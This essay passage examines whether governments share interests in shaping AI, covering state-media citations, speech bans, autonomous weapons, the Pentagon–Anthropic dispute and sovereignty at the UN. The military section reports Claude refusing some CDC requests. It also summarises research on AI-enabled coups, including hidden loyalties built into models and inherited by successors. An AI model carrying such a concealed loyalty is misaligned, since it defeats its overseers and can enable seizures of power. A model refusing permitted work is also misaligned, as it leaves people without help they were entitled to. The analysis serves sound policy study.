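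AI systems that search the web can cite state media in their answers. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined the news sources that seven AI systems cite. When people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations in these answers, but 6.0% when the questions were in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did.

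The figure of 1.65 may overstate how much the systems favor state media. They cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly as often as the outlets' traffic would predict, and commercial outlets 0.61 times as often as their traffic would predict. One possible reason is that many commercial publishers block AI companies from copying their articles or put the articles behind a paywall, whereas a government wants as many people as possible to read its version for free.

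Together with the refusals that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models, these studies show that state power already affects what AI tells people. They support part of premise 4, since values do pass from governments into models, but not premise 3, because no group of governments agreed on any of this. The governments' interests are parallel, in that each government's media promote that government, often against another one. For example, Russian outlets describe the war in Ukraine by who holds the territory, while Ukrainian outlets describe it by the internationally recognised borders.

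### Fraud, incitement and child abuse material

Many limits on what AI may say protect people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists common safety categories compiled from AI companies' frameworks and draft regulations, including child sexual abuse material, help with fraud and support for terrorism. A government needs no selfish motive to ban these, and people would gain if all governments banned them together.

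Much of the Chinese standard has the same purpose, covering discrimination, privacy, defamation and threats to people's health. Unlike the list by Laukkonen and colleagues, it also protects the state itself against subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. An unflattering remark about a country's leaders usually harms only those leaders, whereas a fraudulent message harms someone such as a pensioner who loses her savings.

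Incitement is harder to classify. In 1994 radio broadcasts in Rwanda urged listeners to kill Tutsi, and stopping them could have saved many lives. But a government can also label calls to join a peaceful march as incitement. A rule against incitement protects people only if it is limited to calls for violence and someone independent of the government decides what counts.

The objection therefore justifies specific bans much better than broad ones. "Public order" in the telegraph clause covers both a swindler's telegram and a march organiser's. Governments can be more precise. The cybercrime treaty defines online fraud and child abuse material but leaves out the speech offences in Russia's draft. A wish to protect pensioners and children would not explain choosing a phrase like "public order" for AI when a list of crimes would do.

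### Agreeing on who decides

Most governments want some control over information, but they disagree about how much and over what. If they wrote a common rule for AI, they would be more likely to model it on the telegraph clause (Article 34) than on China's core socialist values. Each state might reserve the right to require that AI services on its territory respect its laws, security and public order. The United States and China could both sign that, since they already accept Article 34, and it would fit the principle of non-interference.

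Under such a rule, a model might help a woman in Lisbon write a leaflet for a march but refuse to help her cousin in a country that bans marches. The woman would be better off than under a common doctrine, because stricter governments could not impose their limits on her. Her cousin would be worse off if the developer had previously been willing to help him and could no longer cite international rules to resist his government.

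Governments could also protect their influence by leaving requirements out of an agreement. For example, requiring models to describe a government equally frankly in every language would undo some of the advantage that governments without a free press get from state media. Developers could check for this with tests like those Waight and colleagues ran. But under the consensus rule, any one of those governments could keep the requirement out of the agreement.

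## Military advantage, autonomous weapons and the use of AI in war

Military strength is the hardest of the four wants to fit into the argument, because two rivals cannot both have the stronger army, while every government can keep the right to cut off messages at home.

### Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each government, with A's first.

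| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A builds regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

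Governments have a parallel interest in military advantage, since each wants it for itself and a government that gets a payoff of 4 leaves its rival with 1. Their joint interest is in restraint, which people share because they pay for the weapons and die in the wars. A conference that favoured its members' joint interests would therefore limit military AI, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

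Such a limit would last only if cheating were discovered quickly. Suppose the two governments face this choice every year, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has been building, after which both build forever. A government that cheats gains 1 a year until it is discovered and loses 1 a year afterwards. If governments weight each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, and discovery takes *k* years, holding back is at least as good as cheating when *d*^*k* is at least one half. Cheating must therefore be discovered within six years if *d* is 0.9, and within three if *d* is 0.8.

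Autonomous weapons are unusually hard to control by treaty, even for governments that sincerely want to. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire may depend only on its software, which its owner can change overnight.

Some governments may not want to limit the weapons. One that expects to win the race could value the race at 3.5 instead of 2, and would then reject even a perfectly verifiable limit. In either case, nobody limits the weapons, which can look like collusion even though rivalry caused it.

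### Keeping the decision on war

Governments that compete for military power can still share an interest in who controls it. One such interest may be in keeping the right to decide when to go to war. Governments gave up part of this right in 1945, when the UN Charter prohibited them from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. But a government that claims self-defence is the first to judge whether its claim is valid, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response.

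Agreements on AI have so far not restricted this right. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the UN's general texts on AI cover only non-military uses. Governments that agree on little else accepted these exemptions, as we would expect if they shared the interest. They may also have thought that military secrecy would make any wider agreement impossible.

Leaders' interest in keeping control over the use of force can also protect people. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Everyone is safer if a software error cannot start a nuclear war. Leaders and the public are more likely to disagree about which humans should decide. A British government can legally send troops into combat without a vote in Parliament, and American presidents have ordered many strikes without one in Congress. The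 agreement did not change either practice.

### Force that does not depend on soldiers

Leaders have good reason to want a human at the top of the chain of command, but less reason to want humans at the bottom, because soldiers can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the possibility of refusal has limited everyone who has tried to seize or keep power by force. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take over a country with hardly any help.

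They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could insist on military AI that is loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could build in a loyalty that nobody else detects, and AI systems that help design their successors could pass it on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

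Soldiers' refusal to follow orders can matter a great deal, but it can also fail. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

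The Beijing case supports one objection to Davidson and colleagues, that human soldiers are not a very reliable safeguard. AI could be a better one. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every vehicle it controlled, and the threat of a court martial would not deter it. Davidson and colleagues propose something close to this, military AI that follows the law, refuses to help with coups and answers to more than one person. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every vehicle at once, while the Chinese army had to replace the general who refused.

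A ruler might also have selfish reasons to hesitate before replacing soldiers with machines. If he replaces 100,000 soldiers, he depends on the engineers who maintain the software, and they could turn the machines on him. Machines also need fuel, repairs and spare parts, so many people could still obstruct him for some time. Parents who would rather not send their children to war have their own reason to want machines to fight instead.

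It is less clear that governments have a joint interest in such forces. Police robots in Thailand would not make Hungary's government safer. But the arms trade could create a joint interest. Tilly argued that governments with weapons from foreign patrons had less need to bargain with their own people, and a patron that could also supply machines to replace soldiers would reduce that need further. The seller would gain money or influence, the buyer would depend less on its own army, and the buyer's people would have less protection from their government. No government has yet replaced its army in this way, so this joint interest is a forecast.

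### What governments have done at the UN

Most governments have asked for rules on autonomous weapons in war. The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject several times. Every member has one vote there, and most of the Assembly's decisions are not binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023: collect governments' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
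| December 2024: hold consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025: finish the elements of an agreement | 164 | 6 | 7 | Included Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States |

A vote for consultations commits a state to very little, so the large majorities are weaker evidence than a treaty would be. The votes against are more informative. Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two under Biden and opposed the third under Trump, so even one state's position depended on its government. Governments in general did not form a bloc. Several of the states with the most to lose from limits resisted them, though most other states did not.

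Many of the others are militarily weaker. In 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty, and West African governments did the same in Sierra Leone a year later. By campaigners' count, more than 120 governments now support one. A state that cannot win an arms race has an obvious reason to want it stopped, particularly if stronger states may well use the weapons on its territory.

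Militarily weaker governments do not always oppose autonomous weapons. Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia and has hurried to automate its drones, because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Governments that support a ban also do not always side with the people they govern. Cuba and Egypt have long called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted fewer references to human rights in the cybercrime treaty. They may prefer rules that restrain stronger governments to rules that restrain their own police.

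The talks that could produce a treaty take place in Geneva among members of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, who decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

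The consensus rule gave those two governments much more influence in Geneva than they had in the General Assembly, and kept the question of binding rules open against the wishes of a large majority. Some progress was still made, because neither government blocked the decision, though either could have. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without them, as governments did with landmines, but it would not bind the states most able to build the weapons.

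Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons, negotiated in Geneva, might do little to protect people from their own government. The 1980 convention deals with armed conflict, so it would not normally cover police robots used at a banned march. A government could give up autonomous weapons in war and still build a police force that cannot refuse orders. No government has to defend this gap in public, but the gap is not evidence of collusion, since the convention was about war long before anyone proposed such robots.

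### What people say about autonomous weapons

In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries around the end of 2020, about three in five people opposed using autonomous weapons in war, and about one in five supported it. Majorities were opposed in both the United States and Russia, whose governments now vote against the UN resolutions. The governments and the public appear to disagree in those two countries, as premise 1 would predict, though they appear to agree in most countries.

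The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey, and the question did not mention what an enemy might do. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans different descriptions of the weapons. He found that support rose considerably when people were told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Ordinary people therefore also respond to the logic of an arms race, and their disagreement with governments may shrink when they consider the same threats as their defence ministry.

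### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic have had the longest public dispute over who may limit military AI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

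That autumn it demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. US agencies can already buy people's location records from data brokers, for example, and an AI model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals.

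Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that he would otherwise either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the 27 February announcements, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

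### The government's case

The government's central argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Congress makes the law and the president commands the forces, and voters can remove them but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Another company could use the same freedom to stop its model from helping to defend an ally, and many people who sided with Anthropic would then want the government to prevail.

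Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. He says a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who relied on dozens of suppliers could hardly plan around each one's own list of forbidden tasks.

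Some evidence supported this concern. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the one that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. The department also said Anthropic had once suggested that officials could phone to ask for an exception to its limits, which would be impractical during a battle.

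Lin's order gives the other side of each incident. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see how the department used it, so the two prohibitions existed only in the contract. According to ABC News, the government replied at a hearing that models are too vast and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, which makes trust in the supplier more important.

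The argument that elected officials should decide is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one for stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military. Anthropic accepted that the department could switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. The government's conduct also weakened its claim that Anthropic was a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum making that claim emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on a newer model.

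### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered financial harm to one company less serious than interfering with military procurement during a war.

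Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The table compares the rulings, using Lin's order and the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so that it fails to work; motive is irrelevant |
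| Could Anthropic interfere? | No, it has no access to models in use | Yes, by how it trains each new version |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism, which violated free speech | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, a later hearing was enough |
| Result | Designation, federal ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

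The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the law she applied, and both courts left the department free to choose its suppliers. They disagreed mainly about whether the government had acted because of the company's opinions or because of the terms it set. As Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Lin did not decide whether setting such terms is itself protected speech.

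Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he held that the president and the secretary should weigh that risk against others. Katsas did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

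Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, which would exclude "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If her warning is right, a government can change what AI companies permit without writing a model specification or passing a new law, because companies will have seen what happened to Anthropic.

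On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees that the judges misread the law, and thinks they relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

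### One government's conduct

The dispute is good evidence that a democratic government may want to remove limits on military AI and punish a company that keeps them, but it cannot show that governments in general want this. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which suggests that at least one rival makes similar demands. But the two governments make these demands partly to compete with each other, and no treaty or conference was involved. An agreement between governments that AI companies must permit all lawful military uses would be much stronger evidence for premise 3.

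A rule like that would resemble the telegraph clause, since each government would decide what was lawful at home. Permitting "all lawful uses" is less dangerous where an elected legislature makes the law and independent courts interpret it than where a ruler controls both the legislature and the courts. A company that accepted those terms everywhere would give both kinds of government the same help.

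The American state was also divided. A federal judge ruled against the administration, and another dissented in the company's favour. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges, and only one supporting the government, from Thayer. Many of Anthropic's supporters once held the offices whose powers were at stake. The sample is far from random, but it fits the idea that officials have an interest in fewer limits on an office only while they hold it.

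Anthropic's terms were not fully human-centric either. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, while the department's lawful uses already included foreign intelligence. The prohibition did not cover a woman organising a march in Lisbon or Jakarta, who also could not vote for or against the president who wanted the limits removed.

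## Sovereignty and who may speak for a people

If governments have a class interest in anything, it should be in recognising one another. Recognition is worth more when more governments grant it, unlike a military advantage, which is worth less once rivals have it too. A government that others recognise can send ambassadors, sign treaties and join international organisations, and it usually gives up little by recognising them in return.

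The Charter of the United Nations, which governments signed in 1945, made this exchange law. The preamble begins with "We the peoples" and ends with "our respective Governments" agreeing to the text. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Under Article 2(7), the Charter does not authorise the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through Security Council enforcement measures.

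The Charter does not define "essentially", and governments soon disagreed about what it meant. In 1946 India complained to the Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin, and South Africa replied that this was a domestic matter. The Assembly discussed it anyway, later condemned apartheid repeatedly, and in 1974 refused to let South Africa's delegation take part. South Africa's government firmly controlled its territory, so even then control did not guarantee that a government could take part.

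### Order among states and justice for people

*Order versus Justice in World Politics*, a chapter of Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), examines what states gain from such rules and what people lose by them. Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, thought any society needs some limits on violence, some expectation that promises will be kept, and some security of possession. States can provide these for one another without a world government. They share an interest in peace, in their own independence and, above all, in preserving the system of states. Great powers have sacrificed smaller states to preserve it, as when they divided Poland in the eighteenth century.

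Preserving the system means stopping any one empire from absorbing the rest. It also means keeping states the main holders of rights in world politics, ahead of churches, companies, movements and individuals, which is an interest governments share.

Bull wrote that when states recognise one another's right to rule at home, they enter a "conspiracy of silence" about the rights of their citizens. If a prisoner has rights against her own government, outsiders may have a duty to help her, which threatens this mutual recognition. Governments break the silence selectively. In the 1970s the world heard about the rights of black South Africans because African governments had taken up their cause, while no powerful group of states did the same for Tibetans in China or Nagas in India.

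Bull still did not think states should abandon the bargain. Governments disagreed about what human rights are, so he expected that a UN which put those rights before peace would fail to keep the peace and achieve little justice. He also doubted that anyone else could say what humanity wants. In his view, private groups that speak for the planet have no process for reconciling people's interests, whereas even a tyrannical government expresses the perceived interests of some part of the world. He called states a "distorting lens" for viewing the common good, but he knew of no better way to view it. There are many more campaign groups now than in 1977, but the public still does not elect them.

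### The right to sell a country's oil

Recognition is also worth money. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge described two privileges that the world grants almost anyone who controls a country, however they came to power. The resource privilege lets them sell the country's natural resources and give the buyer valid ownership. The borrowing privilege lets them take out loans that the country must repay, even under a later government.

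Pogge compared the resource privilege with a robbery. Thieves who overpower the guards at a warehouse can sell the goods, but the buyer does not legally own them. If officers overpower an elected government and sell the country's oil, however, foreign courts and police will protect the buyer's ownership.

The two privileges make a coup more attractive. Suppose plotters succeed with probability *p*, gain *V* if they succeed and lose *C* if they fail. On average they gain by trying only if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*. With a one in four chance of success and a loss of 30 for failure, *V* must be more than 90. If they could get only 60, from taxes at home, the coup would not be worth attempting. If oil sales add 40 and foreign loans add 20, *V* rises to 120 and the coup is worth attempting. The people lose the oil money, and any later elected government inherits the debt, which weakens it against the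 next plotters.

Pogge thought this helped explain why resource-rich countries, such as Nigeria, so often had bad governments. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy, and military officers have also seized power in countries with few resources to sell.

Governments do not obviously share an interest in these privileges. A president gains when foreign banks lend to him, but the same banks might lend to the colonel who overthrows him. Presidents would do better under a rule that protected only those already in office, and African governments have adopted a rule close to that. The African Union suspends countries after military coups, as it did with Mali, Niger and Gabon, but has rarely punished a president who rigged an election or abolished a term limit. This practice looks more like a class interest than Pogge's privileges do, although a rule against coups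 also protects voters.

The borrowing privilege also helps legitimate governments. Lenders charge a country less if they expect its future governments to repay, so a poor democracy can build a port more cheaply. Pogge wanted elected governments to keep this advantage. He proposed that new democracies amend their constitutions to say that the country will not repay loans made to future usurpers, and that an international panel decide who counts as a usurper. Banks would then have good reason not to lend to usurpers.

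### Myanmar's two representatives

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021. Within days it tried to withdraw about $1 billion of the country's money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and American officials blocked the transfer. On 26 February Kyaw Moe Tun, whom the elected government had appointed as ambassador to the UN, urged other countries not to legitimise the army. The army dismissed him the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026).

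Almost six years later, Kyaw Moe Tun still holds Myanmar's seat. A committee of nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, examines delegates' credentials each year. It has repeatedly postponed choosing between him and the army's nominee, a former colonel called Aung Thurein. It did so again on 2 December 2026, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). In September, the military-backed government declared Kyaw Moe Tun's status as ambassador revoked and said it was seeking legal action against him through Interpol and American agencies.

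The committee left Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, in place without ruling for either side or recognising the National Unity Government, the parallel government he represents. In a statement carried by Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 civil society groups overstate this outcome by calling it a public rejection of the army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing. The committee also left Afghanistan's existing delegate in place after the Taliban took over, according to ASIL Insights (2022). The Taliban control nearly all of Afghanistan, so that case is an even clearer exception to the rule that whoever controls a country represents it.

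The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, made the opposite choice in February 2022, when it heard the army's lawyers in The Gambia's case accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Judge Joan Donoghue explained that the parties are "states, not particular governments", according to Myanmar Now's *UN court’s decision to allow junta to represent Myanmar*. For the first time, different governments represented one member state in two parts of the UN.

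Just Security's *Rohingya Justice Inching Forward* explains that international law sometimes accepts a regime that seized power illegally, because refusing would be impractical. In Myanmar, though, the army had not consolidated its control. The army defended taking part in the genocide case at the International Court of Justice by arguing that the court would otherwise have proceeded without Myanmar's input (Mizzima, *Myanmar junta hails ICJ genocide case defence as ‘national duty’*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026).

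The elected government also represented the Rohingya poorly. Aung San Suu Kyi went to The Hague in 2019 to defend Myanmar against the genocide charge, and most Rohingya could not vote in the 2020 election that her party won. The National Unity Government has since promised to replace the citizenship law that excludes them. An ambassador with a good claim to represent most of a country may therefore have a much weaker claim to represent the people in greatest danger.

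Lacking the seat has not cut the army off from money or weapons. It still sells natural gas to Thailand and China, despite European and American sanctions on the state gas company, so it has much of Pogge's resource privilege without the seat. DVB reported that 63 army air strikes killed at least 100 people in the two weeks after the genocide ruling. Myanmar's neighbours in the regional organisation ASEAN, which have kept the army's leaders out of their summits since 2021, were considering a "gradual return" in November, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN to defer decision on Myanmar’s return at upcoming summit* (2026).

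Governments did not automatically side with whoever held the capital, which counts against the idea that they always protect others in power. But they also lost very little by postponing a decision, and several kept doing business with the army.

### People without a seat

Nearly everyone has a government at the UN. But the Charter opens membership only to states, so many people depend on a government they did not choose, or one that is hostile to them, to represent them there.

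| Who has no seat | Who speaks for them at the UN | Other ways to be heard |
|---|---|---|
| Peoples without a state, such as the Kurds | The governments of the countries where they live | Advisory forums, such as the one for indigenous peoples, half of whose members governments nominate |
| People without any nationality, including most Rohingya | Often nobody with a duty to do so | The UN's refugee agency, which depends on governments for most of its money |
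| Opposition movements | The government they oppose | Occasional observer status, which the Palestine Liberation Organization received in 1974 |
| Future generations | Today's governments | A declaration on their interests that governments adopted in 2024 |

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane disputed the common view that a global institution has the right to make rules if states have agreed to it. They argued that a government that ignores its citizens doesn't have their consent to pass on, and that weak states often agree because staying out would harm them too much. Even in a democracy, they added, so many officials stand between a voter and an international agency that the voter has little control over what it does.

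Buchanan and Keohane thought the conditions for global democracy did not exist, so they did not demand a world parliament. They wanted an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states and to pass several other tests. It should not violate basic human rights, should do more good than the feasible alternatives, and should follow its stated aims and procedures. It should also publish enough information for outsiders to criticise it, and be able to change its goals in response.

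By this standard, an AI agency with fifty member governments could be legitimate even if one with all 193 was not. But the smaller agency would leave people in the other 143 countries without a representative. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that would speak for them in the larger agency, but if China were outside the smaller one, nobody there would have the job of speaking for them. The tests of human rights and openness would have to protect people in the excluded countries instead.

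### What sovereignty protects

Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, defended non-interference in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) without assuming that most governments are good. He argued that people with a common history have a right to work out their politics among themselves, even if the result is not liberal or democratic. Foreigners should normally presume that a government fits its community, because they know less about the place and will not live with the consequences. If the people themselves think it does not fit, they may rebel, but foreigners may not do so for them.

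Walzer imagined that Sweden had a chemical that could be added to Algeria's water supply to turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would forget their old political and religious culture and would not miss it. Walzer thought the Swedes should not use the chemical, even if the new government would be better. He allowed foreign intervention in a few situations, such as when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people.

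The philosopher David Luban replied to Walzer that a government may fit its people as a boot fits a face. People who obey because they fear the police have not chosen anything, and foreigners can learn little from their silence about what they want. Walzer's presumption is therefore weakest where people cannot speak safely, and those are also the places where outsiders have the most trouble learning what people want.

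John Rawls set stricter conditions in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he gives rights to peoples rather than to states in the traditional sense. His imaginary Kazanistan is not a liberal democracy, and only Muslims may hold high office there. But it does not attack its neighbours, it respects basic human rights, it tolerates other religions, and its officials consult the country's different groups and answer their objections. Rawls thought liberal peoples should treat such a people as an equal. An "outlaw state", which violates basic rights or attacks others, loses its claim to equal treatment. Many governments that invoke sovereignty, including Myanmar's military government, would fail his conditions.

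Weak countries have good historical reasons for wanting a firmer rule against outside intervention, since colonial powers claimed to be improving the people they conquered. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised other states to drive Iraq out. Defending Kuwait's sovereignty gave Kuwaitis their country back and also restored an unelected emir to his throne.

Sovereignty served only the rulers in Myanmar in 2008. After Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing, the generals kept most foreign aid workers out of the worst-hit region for weeks, even though survivors needed food and clean water.

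In Kuwait, sovereignty kept out foreigners who wanted to replace the people's choices with their own. In Myanmar, it kept out foreigners who wanted to save lives and would have left politics to the Burmese. Non-interference is therefore easiest to justify when it protects people from armies and annexation, and hardest when it denies them food, news, refuge in exile or a court that hears prisoners' complaints. Some cases remain difficult because the people themselves disagree. If foreign donors press a country to let daughters inherit equally, most voters may resent the pressure while many daughters are grateful for it.

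### Sovereignty in proposals for AI

AI gives smaller countries a new reason to worry about foreign control. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. A model trained abroad on foreign values could also change people's beliefs without their noticing, as Walzer's chemical would, though the change would be much less thorough and people could stop using the model.

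Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a roadmap that governments would negotiate around the UN's new dialogue on AI. It would make national AI rules more compatible "while preserving national sovereignty". They see universal membership as the UN's main source of legitimacy, though they also want companies, scientists and campaign groups to take part. Buchanan and Keohane's objection applies to the membership claim, since a signature from Myanmar's army would do little to make a rule legitimate for the people the army bombs. The roadmap would still constrain governments' own use of AI through minimum standards for transparency, audits and human oversight.

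The United States used the same language to oppose global rules. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and presented American technology as a way for other countries to gain AI sovereignty. A country that accepted the offer would avoid a UN regulator but depend on American suppliers, whose terms the US government can influence, as the dispute with Anthropic showed.

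In both examples, sovereignty belongs to countries, and it is unclear how much of it their people would have. A government could use its sovereignty to require that models speak a neglected language well and know the local law, which would help almost everyone who lives there. It could also require models to refuse to explain how to organise a march. The phrase "preserving national sovereignty" covers both requirements, and a government that wanted to impose the second would have no reason to ask for clearer wording.

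## When governments have agreed to limits on their own power

Governments have written many human rights treaties, which they would never have done if they cared only about one another's freedom to rule. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union, five other communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained.

The Declaration gives everyone a right to peaceful assembly, which would cover the march in Budapest. But it is not binding, and Article 29 allows governments to limit rights for the sake of "public order", a phrase also found in the telegraph clause. The Declaration is stricter than that clause because it permits only limits that a democratic society could justly require.

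The UN torture convention of 1984 is binding, and more than 170 states have joined. Members must make torture a crime, train their police not to use it and compensate victims. They may not justify it by an emergency, or even a war. But the convention's definition of torture leaves out pain from lawful punishments, so a state that flogs people under its criminal code can argue that the convention does not apply.

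The landmine treaty of 1997 owes more to campaigners. In 1996 the members of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments that wanted a ban to return within about a year to sign one. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and they let the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attend and speak. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea, and pulled out when it did not get them. Under the 1980 convention's consensus rule, it could have stopped the treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed.

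Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Many people in those countries share that fear, so their governments were not obviously acting against their people's interests.

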